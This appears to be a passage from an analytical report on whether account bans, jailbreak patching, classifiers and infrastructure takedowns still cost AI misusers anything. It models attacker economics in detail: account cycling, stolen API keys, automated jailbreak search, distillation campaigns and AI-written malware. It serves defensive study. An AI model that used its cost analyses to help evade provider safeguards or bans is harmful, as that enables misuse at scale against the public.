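| Alibaba | Peak day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

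An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's, and the attacker loses little when it is banned. An attacker who sends hundreds a day from each account needs fewer accounts, but each one is more conspicuous and a bigger loss. The lowest request counts may also partly reflect resellers' accounts that mostly served other customers.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has also reported a network of this size. In October, it tied more than 15,000 accounts to a coordinated attempt to distill the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

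A company can also get the material without opening any accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recordings of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and the recordings came from intermediaries that had logged the exchanges while passing requests along. Banning the intermediaries' accounts would stop them from making new recordings, but SenseTime would keep the ones it had bought.

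### Bans compared with the value of the work

If an attacker runs N accounts, each costs a to replace, and each lasts L days on average before a ban, then replacing them costs

N × a / L

per day. Take a campaign the size of Alibaba's at its peak, with 3,500 accounts and 3 million exchanges a day. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange is worth one cent more than the attacker pays for it. The work is then worth $30,000 a day. The table shows what bans would cost.

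| Price of a replacement account | Cost per day if accounts last 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $910 | $130 | $30 |
| $5 | $17,500 | $2,500 | $583 |
| $50 | $175,000 | $25,000 | $5,833 |
| $300 | $1,050,000 | $150,000 | $35,000 |

If an account costs the average American price of a phone check, bans cost the attacker 3 percent of the value of the work, even if every account lasts only a day. At $5 an account, the provider would have to ban each one within about 14 hours to make the campaign unprofitable. At $50, banning them after five or six days would be enough.

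Faster bans therefore raise an attacker's costs in proportion to the price of an account. If accounts cost $5 each, halving their life from seven days to three and a half adds $2,500 a day to the attacker's costs, about 8 percent of the value of the work. At $50 each, the same change adds $25,000 a day and turns a small profit into a loss. This is the main economic argument for identity checks and other measures that make accounts harder to replace.

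The calculation assumes that software switches to another account without delay. If a replacement instead takes a day to start work, the attacker loses another $8.57 of work per ban, more than the $5 price of an account. Lost work can therefore be the largest part of the loss, and attackers can limit it by keeping spare accounts ready.

### When the account belongs to someone else

An attacker who steals an account may pay nothing for it, in which case a ban mainly hurts the rightful owner. The attacker may not even need a password. Businesses connect their software to AI models with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, and anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Attackers can also steal session tokens, which services use to recognize users who have already logged in.

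Anthropic traced a month-long campaign in spring 2026 to one French-speaking activist who used only stolen API keys. The activist's 42 targets included European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and the activist got into at least 14 of them. Software rotated among the stolen keys, so the activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

Criminals have also begun to steal AI access during other break-ins. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A Russian-speaking group stole an AI vendor's keys and automatically switched its own work to them. The same group later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. In all these cases the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic found no breach of its own systems.

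If the provider bans the whole account after such a theft, a legitimate business may lose a service that its own products depend on, but waiting to be sure lets the attacker keep working. The better response is usually to cancel the stolen key or session and let the owner issue a new one, which cuts off the attacker while the customer keeps the account.

Even that may fail if the thief still controls the owner's computer. Anthropic describes malicious software, disguised as a popular AI program, that collected the new session after each reset. The attacker could then replace lost access with almost no effort until the victim found and removed the software. Attackers can also buy access instead of stealing it, because some criminal groups now specialize in stealing it and sell it through brokers.

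### What bans still achieve

A ban interrupts an attack, and during a long task the interruption can set the attacker back more than losing the account. But some attackers prepare for interruptions. Chinese-speaking operators who Anthropic believes were based in Changsha saved their target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so that their AI agents could resume mid-campaign. An attacker who keeps such records outside the banned account can continue the attack from a new one.

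A ban also has to come in time. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates once went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning them the next day would not have helped that victim, though it might have protected later victims.

Defenders have more time to stop influence campaigns, because operators need weeks or months to build an audience. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. It found little sign that real people had engaged with most of them. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before an audience could form. That may be true, but most of the influence material it found drew little genuine interest anyway, so the small audience is weak evidence that the ban kept the audience from growing.

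A provider may learn things from an account that remain useful after the ban. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote criticism of the United States. Its staff had ChatGPT write and edit their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts how, in August, an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led investigators to a much larger effort. That effort centered on an expert institute supposedly based in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia.

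A single user can reveal a lot to investigators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who laid out tactics for harassing critics of China. Investigators then searched public sources and found activity against dissidents around the world that was consistent with some of those tactics. In another case, OpenAI found that a scam network's conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, which fits other reporting that criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to run scams.

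Most of this intelligence came from what users typed while their accounts still worked. If a provider bans an account at the first suspicious message, it may never learn who else is involved, but continuing to watch the account allows some harm to continue. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the Claude model's launch.

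Knowing how an attacker works can also make the next ban quicker. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and expected the operation to try again with new ones, so it built detection based on the operation's behavior. A new phone number would not evade that detection. The operator would have to change his habits or his software, which may take more effort than opening a thirtieth account.

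Bans probably work best against casual misusers. Someone with one account, no stock of phone numbers and only a passing interest in a harmful project may stop when banned, or may never start for fear of losing the account. Published evidence for this is thin, because companies' threat reports concentrate on unusual and persistent cases. People who give up after one ban leave nothing further to report, so these reports make bans look less effective than they are across all users.

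### Banning linked accounts together

Pooled accounts are cheaper to run when they share software, payment methods or a timetable, but these shared features can reveal to a provider that the accounts belong together. In February's case, DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic now tries to trace a reseller's accounts to the organization behind them and act against the whole group instead of banning accounts one at a time.

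In the earlier example, losing 3,500 accounts one by one costs the attacker $17,500 at $5 each, provided spares are ready. If the provider instead bans all of them on the same day, and the attacker has no spares and needs a week to rebuild, the attacker also forgoes $210,000 worth of work. The total loss is then $227,500, or 13 times as large.

An attacker can guard against this cheaply by keeping a second pool of accounts. Another 3,500 accounts would cost $17,500, far less than losing a week's work, and would protect the attacker as long as the provider didn't connect the two pools. Alibaba had such a reserve. To hurt an attacker this well prepared, a provider has to find both pools before banning either, or recognize the attacker's work when it reappears elsewhere.

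Banning a reseller's pool of accounts can disrupt several customers at once. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and a China-based dating-app studio relied on similar resellers. Over two weeks in April, the studio's Claude-powered personas sent about 2.36 million messages to people who believed they were talking to humans. Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio's employees and a group of throwaway accounts.

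Providers can also try to stop attackers from opening replacement accounts. After banning accounts belonging to a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, OpenAI blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such a block raises R only if the provider can recognize the applicants, and a block that is too broad also shuts out innocent people who live nearby.

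### Moving to another model

Even if one company enforces a ban perfectly, the attacker can still use a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. An attacker who already uses several models can quickly replace one that becomes unavailable.

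Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, made a similar move for a different reason. According to Anthropic, it gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities because that model's safeguards made the results worse. It turned instead to the older Opus 4.6 and to a competitor's leading model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. Zhipu could replace its accounts, but more accounts would not have made Fable's answers more useful.

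Bans are even less effective against open-weight models, because the developer has no account to ban. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model and would still have had access to it if every American AI company had banned them. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on rented computers, the hosting company can close their account, but the attacker can copy the model's files to another host.

Open models limit how much a ban can cost an attacker. Suppose a criminal earns $10,000 a month with a closed model and could earn $8,000 with an open one, after paying to run it. A permanent ban from the closed model would cost the criminal $2,000 a month, even if the provider detected every new account. Open models trail closed ones by several months, and that gap may be worth a lot to an attacker who needs the newest abilities, but it may be worth nothing for routine fraud or an attack on an old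 print server.

Account cycling may also help narrow the gap. Anthropic says that Zhipu trained its GLM models on exchanges collected through fraudulent accounts, and that it tried to copy American models' hacking abilities shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. How much this helped GLM-5.3's performance is unknown. To the extent that it helped, the failure to keep Zhipu out also weakened bans against everyone else, because people banned from Claude can now download a model that learned from it.

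## Can AI companies still patch jailbreaks faster than attackers find new ones?

A banned attacker can return with a new account and the same jailbreak. To block the jailbreak, the company has to change its safeguards. Deploying the change is easier than patching software because the company runs the model on its own servers, so a fix protects every conversation at once and leaves no patch gap. The company can also keep the fix private, which gives attackers much less to study than a published security update does.

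When an AI company detects that a jailbreak has worked, it blocks the jailbreak and its likely variants and bans the user, so the attacker has to search for another. The attacker loses most if the jailbreak was universal, because a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a subject and can support a whole project.

Suppose a new jailbreak takes H hours to find and then works for L hours before the company blocks it. An attacker who starts searching again as soon as each jailbreak is blocked has a working one L/(L + H) of the time. If L is 24 hours, that is 19 percent of the time when H is 100 hours, 80 percent when H is six hours, and 98 percent when H is half an hour.

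H also depends on how widely the last patch generalizes. Suppose an entirely new jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, while a variant of the old one takes one hour. The average search lasts 3.9 hours if a variant gets past nine patches in ten, but 27.1 hours if it gets past only one in ten.

### Learning from one caught jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a company could block jailbreaks after seeing a single example. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defenses of the time within hours of release, so the researchers proposed putting less effort into building a perfect defense and more into fixing failures quickly.

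The researchers tried six known jailbreak strategies on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a filter that checked requests before the model answered. They gave the defense one or more successful attacks from each strategy, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions it had not been given. They also counted how often the system refused harmless requests from real chatbot conversations.

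In the most successful defense, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the jailbreaks observed for each strategy, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. With one observed example of each strategy, this cut the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Without them, about 12 percent of attacks still got through the retrained filter, compared with about 1.3 percent with all 1,000.

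Cutting the success rate of altered attacks by a factor of 15 hinders someone typing attempts by hand much more than someone running a program. If one altered attack in three worked before the patch, about one in 47 would work afterward. The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, so they didn't test attackers who study the new filter and adapt to it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how such a system responds may be able to design attacks that get around it.

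Companies now run versions of this cycle on much stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, blocking it and testing again. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that Astra resisted them. In one set of tests, half the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra still refused most of them, which is better evidence of generalization than resisting familiar attacks would be.

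### What stronger filters did to search time

Anthropic developed constitutional classifiers to make jailbreaks take longer to find. These AI models check a chatbot's conversations for forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. When a new kind of attack appears, staff can revise the list and generate more examples.

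*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype defense and a reward of up to $15,000 for anyone who found a universal jailbreak for it. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A more practical version let through 4.4 percent of 10,000 machine-written attacks, while the model without classifiers let through 86 percent. This version raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

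In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by classifiers, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total on it. Four of them got past all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and one did it with a universal jailbreak. The total hours don't show how long any of the four needed. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the event tested how hard jailbreaks were to find but not the patching that would normally follow.

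Later tests recorded how long each jailbreak took to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious jailbreaks against the previous generation of classifiers. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and those four took 27 hours to find on average.

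Some attacks had succeeded because the classifiers judged requests and answers separately. Anthropic replaced them with one that reads each answer together with the request, a much broader patch than blocking particular jailbreaks. Attackers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, and the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. The change increased computing use by half, so the researchers redesigned the system twice to reduce it.

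| Version | Attempts per serious jailbreak | Reported search time | Requests refused in normal use | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 53,000 | 27 hours (average, universal) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Combined classifier | 113,000 | 100 hours (one universal) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage check | 114,000 | 33 hours (average, serious) | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 30 hours (one serious) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

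The search times cover different kinds of jailbreak, so they do not form a trend. The final version's low rate is also based on a single find in 1,736 hours of testing. At the first row's rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time, so luck may explain part of the improvement. No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

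The reduction in computation is more certain. The final version screens every exchange using signals from inside the model as it writes, and passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports that this adds about 1 percent to the computation required. That is low enough for a company to check every conversation, and it has to detect a jailbreak before it can patch it.

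A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32 percent with the other.

### How long experts need

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. In December 2025 it reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and seven hours. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards, so companies can't count on more capable models to resist jailbreaks without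 that work.

Results from 2026 do not show another jump. In the spring, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

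GPT-5.6 followed in July. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the attacks that had made Claude Opus 4 worse at science. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

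These times come from specialists with unusual access. For tests of biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and it switched off some enforcement. An ordinary attacker without a published jailbreak to copy would probably need longer.

An attacker can also pick a model that is easier to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks, but the testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. OpenAI had already blocked the attacks the institute reported when FAR.AI published these results, three weeks after GPT-5.6's launch. Open-weight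 models are even easier to jailbreak, by a factor of about 15 in Davies's estimate, and their developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### From search time to risk

Whether six hours or 100 hours of searching is enough to deter an attacker depends on how much effort the attacker will accept. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could turn search times into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. The attacker in the paper's example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

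Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A paid red team then tries to get the safeguarded model to fulfill them. The company records how many hours each tester spends evading safeguards and combines the results into E(r), the hours needed to get r requests fulfilled.

Bans add hours to this total. Constantly banning the testers would leave them less time to search and make the results erratic, so the company just tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get past the company's identity checks.

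How long a company takes to patch a jailbreak determines how many requests an attacker can get answered with it. The hypothetical company retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours. During the test, it also retrains them whenever a tester has had three requests fulfilled, because experts in the example judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day.

Next, experts estimate p₀(t), the chance that a novice succeeds after t hours with an unguarded model. If the novice makes Q requests an hour, the guarded model's curve, p₁, satisfies

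p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) hours later. Expected harm per year is then

R = aD ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long novices keep trying. The company subtracts the harm it would expect if the model did not exist, and releases the model only if the difference is below its limit.

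Clymer and colleagues leave E(r) to measurement. As an illustration that is not in their paper, let each jailbreak serve k requests before a patch, and let each search take H hours and lead to b bans that cost B hours apiece. Then

E(r) = (r/k)(H + bB).

Suppose the novice needs 90 answers and 200 hours of other work. Suppose also that novices give up after 200 hours on average, and that the number still trying falls exponentially. The table starts with a 30-hour search, three requests per jailbreak, and five bans per search, each of which delays the novice by two hours.

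| Change from the starting case | Hours of evasion | Novices who last long enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.09% |
| No bans | 900 | 0.4% |
| Patches miss most variants, so searches average 3.9 hours | 417 | 4.6% |
| Slower patches, so each jailbreak serves 30 requests | 120 | 20% |
| Automated search that takes half an hour | 315 | 7.6% |
| Automated search, and six minutes to replace an account | 30 | 32% |
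| No safeguards | 0 | 37% |

Automating the search raises the share of novices who get far enough about 80-fold. But bans then account for nearly all the remaining effort, and a program that sends more requests may trigger more bans. If each search led to 50 bans, and each ban took two hours to get around, evasion would take 3,015 hours, far longer than searching by hand. Automated search therefore helps this attacker a great deal only if software can also replace the banned accounts, as account cycling already does for some groups.

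The company would underestimate the risk if its testers searched by hand while attackers used software. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by requiring that testers have at least the resources that attackers have, including other AI models, and that testing continue after release. A company that follows these rules should see E(r) fall when automated search becomes widely available.

The company would then have a month to respond. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard, and the risk took three months to cross the limit because harmful projects take time. A month is therefore enough in that example, but the company has to fix the problem within that month. If software can find a replacement for each blocked jailbreak in half an hour, blocking them one at a time will not bring E(r) back up. The paper's remaining option is to restrict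 access to the model.

### Searching where the company can see

Pessimists about patching expect attackers never to run out of jailbreak variants. They have a precedent in image recognition, where a decade of research on making programs resist deliberately misleading pictures produced "limited progress", in Nicholas Carlini's words, quoted by Peng and colleagues. Automated search has defeated many published defenses, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

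Defenders can automate the search too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000, far more than most attackers can afford but a modest sum for a company that can use each result to protect all its users.

A stronger reason for optimism is that someone attacking a hosted model has to send attempts to the company trying to stop them. Against Anthropic's classifiers, testers made between 53,000 and 198,000 attempts for each serious jailbreak they found. If a company banned each account after 100 blocked requests, an attacker who needed 198,000 attempts would use up 1,980 accounts. Those accounts would cost about $500 at the average US price of a phone verification, or $99,000 at $50 each.

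Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. Anthropic notes that in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. OpenAI scans across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. Measures like these make an attacker's search longer as evidence builds up, unless the attacker can keep switching to clean accounts.

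However, most of this evidence comes from failed attempts. Live safeguards miss the successful jailbreaks, so the company may learn of them only from a later review or an outside report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many accounts, leaving little evidence on each one. A pool like the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot could make 198,000 attempts in a week with each account sending only six requests a day. But jailbreak attempts often trigger a classifier, which gives the company a better chance of connecting the accounts.

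On balance, the evidence suggests that companies can patch jailbreaks faster than attackers find new ones when a model is well guarded and its provider can link accounts, but not for most other models. Even with those advantages, the provider must respond quickly. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day after American government testers found flaws that could let someone hijack its ChatGPT Agent. Those were partly ordinary software flaws, though, and blocking a whole family of jailbreaks may take longer.

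### One answer or months of help

Patching works best against people who need a model's help for a long time. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need accurate, detailed answers to the great majority of their questions, and could not tell which answers were wrong. The novice also lacks the automatic grader that Anthropic gave participants in its public test, and could check an answer only by trying to follow it. In the table's starting case, the novice needs 30 jailbreaks to get 90 answers, and each jailbreak takes 40 hours, including the time lost to bans.

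According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added protections to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, a fix the next day comes too late. This is the case for an expert who lacks only one step of a dangerous process, even if the same process would take a novice months. Peng and colleagues say rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases, and Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant damage.

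Hacking is often closer to the single-answer case. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, and can keep it after the company blocks the jailbreak that produced it. Claude Mythos Preview took about 12 hours to build its eight Firefox exploits. If an attacker had used a jailbreak for this, a patch 24 hours later would have blocked the jailbreak but left all eight exploits working.

As models improve, attackers can also do more harm before a company patches a jailbreak. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Two months later, it judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Astra is harder to jailbreak, but an attacker who succeeds can do much more in the same 24 hours.

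## Do shared indicators and infrastructure takedowns still cost attackers anything?

A patch or a ban protects the users of one product, while a shared list of indicators can protect any organization that acts on it. How much the list hinders an attacker depends on which traces it contains. The attacker can change some in seconds, but changing others requires learning a new way of working.

### The Pyramid of Pain

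In 2013 the security blogger David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble losing them causes an attacker, in a diagram called the Pyramid of Pain. Mandiant had just published its report on the Chinese group APT1, and Bianco thought almost nobody was using the data well. Defenders discussed the report's long list of domain names but paid little attention to an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools.

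The pyramid has six levels. File fingerprints form the base, followed by internet addresses and then domain names. The fourth level is artifacts, which are distinctive traces a tool leaves on a network or computer, such as a misplaced space in the text it sends to websites to identify itself. The fifth is the tools themselves. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's habits of work, such as breaking in by emailing documents with malicious code inside.

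The 2013 entries in the table come from Bianco's blog, including the post *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). The last column is a judgment based on later evidence.

| Level | Cost of changing it in 2013 | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | Almost nothing, since changing one bit is enough | Little, because the cost was already near zero |
| Internet addresses | Little or nothing, using anonymizing services or rented networks of hijacked computers | Little, because the attacker still needs a supply of addresses |
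| Domain names | A fee, and up to a day or two before the domain works everywhere | Less labor, but the fee and the wait remain |
| Artifacts | Time to work out what gave the tool away and fix it | A faster fix, once the attacker knows the cause |
| Tools | Finding or writing another program and learning to use it | A large fall in programming time |
| Habits of work | Learning new ways to attack | Uncertain, though AI agents can now search for alternatives |

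Bianco also considered how much work each level requires of the defender. Tracking addresses may mean managing hundreds of entries, each in use only briefly, and checking many false alarms. Learning to recognize attackers' working habits takes a lot of effort at first but little afterward, while attackers have to put in effort every time they change those habits.

AI weakens that argument wherever it makes the changes cheap. If the five addresses on the APT33 list described earlier cost $5 each to replace and the seven domains cost $10 each, replacing everything on the list would cost $95 plus a little labor, so AI can't save attackers much at these lower levels of the pyramid. If defenders can also recognize the group's main tool, and a programmer paid $100 an hour needs three weeks to write another, replacing it adds $12,000. If a model cuts the work to one day, it adds $800.

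### Malware that changes its own code

File fingerprints were a weak defense even before AI. About 560,000 new malicious files appear every day, according to Virtualization Review, too many for any antivirus company to list in time. Attackers can now use AI to automatically vary their scripts and their fake sign-in pages, so almost every attack looks new to the defender.

In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that uses Google's Gemini model while running to help disguise its own code. Other malware, which suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organizations, contains large amounts of harmless filler that a model wrote. Google's analysts say such techniques are often still experimental.

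Filler code weakens indicators in the middle of the pyramid more than those at the bottom. Defenders can recognize new versions of a known tool by its "fuzzy" fingerprint, which stays similar when a file changes moderately. That match may fail if a model can easily replace most of a file's contents. But filler can also make malware easier to detect. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, and another contained comments identifying unused blocks of code.

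A model's provider can also cut off access for malware that depends on a commercial model. The developers of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone, seem to have expected this. They can send the program a new access key or server address without reinstalling it, so blocking one key or server may not end the infection.

### How much AI malware reaches victims

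Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) measured how much of this malware reaches real organizations. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 files from its own analysis service, the public malware collection VirusTotal, and published research. The set included anything connected with AI, from ransomware written with a model's help to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its file name.

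Only 12 of the 405 files (3 percent) turned up on customers' computers. Researchers' demonstrations were the largest group among the rest, and some demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money. Organizations had uploaded others to test their own defenses, and still others were conventional malware posing as AI products.

All 12 files set off alerts, and none required a new method of detection. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think was partly written by an AI model. Its developer compiled all seven within six days. Each had a new fingerprint, but they did similar things, such as turning off Windows' built-in antivirus, deleting backup copies and displaying a ransom note. A rule that recognizes this behavior can catch all seven and would probably catch the next version too.

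The most widespread file was a fake recipe-finding app that reached more than 50 organizations. A valid digital signature made it look legitimate at first. Palo Alto's software flagged it as suspicious because the signer was unusual and the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. The signing certificate no longer works, and a model cannot generate a new one because a trusted company has to issue it.

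The 3 percent figure may be too low. Unit 42 searched customers' records for exact fingerprints, the indicator that self-altering malware changes most easily, so it would have missed any copy that had rewritten itself. The records also end in June 2025, before models became good at building exploits. Finally, the 405 files could not include malware that nobody had yet linked to AI.

The finding about behavior does not depend on how common the malware is, but it is based on only 12 files, and not all of them contained AI-written code. Unit 42 included one because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait.

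### Detection by behavior

Behavior is harder to change than code because much of it follows from what the attacker wants. Ransomware can contain any amount of filler code, but it still has to make the victim's files unusable. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a method for making detection harder to evade. It is based on Bianco's principle that detection higher up the pyramid takes attackers more effort to evade.

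AI may reduce that burden too. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a case from June in which an attacker built a laboratory run by AI agents. The agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them against different security products and reported the results.

The cost of such a search follows the same c/p rule as the cost of exploits. If each trial costs 10 cents and one variation in 100 gets past a product, a successful variation costs $10 on average. If it also has to get past two other products, each of which independently misses one in 100, the average cost rises to $100,000. The real increase would be smaller, because products that look for the same behavior tend to miss the same variations. Still, an attacker who doesn't know which product a victim uses has to test against several.

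An attacker can test malware in private, unlike someone searching for a jailbreak. But a test may still expose the malware if the security product forwards suspicious files to its maker, as Palo Alto's products do.

Defenders must also be able to observe the behavior. According to Virtualization Review, software that monitors a computer mostly cannot detect what happens inside the web browser. If an attacker tricks a user into granting access through a genuine sign-in page, there may be no malicious file or network traffic to find.

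### Takedowns of attack services

Addresses, domains and servers still cost attackers money, no matter how well an AI model writes code. Police and companies have tried to raise that cost by seizing whole services at once, and researchers have measured the results.

Some of the best evidence concerns booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter soon resumed business under a new domain name.

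A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined several sets of attack records with data on visits to the seized sites. More than half of the booters came back, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. Even if the drop had stayed that large for all six weeks, the seizures would have prevented only about one to two and a half weeks' worth of attacks.

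Police seized 13 more booter domains in May 2023, with little apparent effect on attacks. All of the booters returned, half of them within two days.

A new domain name is cheap, but booters that returned under one had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors, even though the sites looked much the same. The operators had mainly lost an address that customers knew, rather than a tool. The total number of attacks recovered, so customers evidently found other ways to buy them.

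Booter operators may find it harder to regain users' trust than to replace lost customers. Alongside the seizures, British police ran fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered that buying attacks was illegal. Vu and colleagues found from forum and chat messages that users felt less safe as the campaign went on, and that some operators left the business. An earlier British campaign had used search advertisements to warn people looking for booters. It cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

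### Takedowns of relay networks

Attackers can hide their location by sending traffic through someone else's device. Residential proxy networks sell access to household connections, so an attack appears to come from an ordinary home near the target. The devices include phones, routers and smart TVs running relay software, often without their owners' knowledge.

In October 2025 the co-founder of Spur, a company that tracks proxy networks, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that Spur had seen 250 million different proxy addresses in 90 days. Adding one to a blocklist therefore does little to hinder an attacker.

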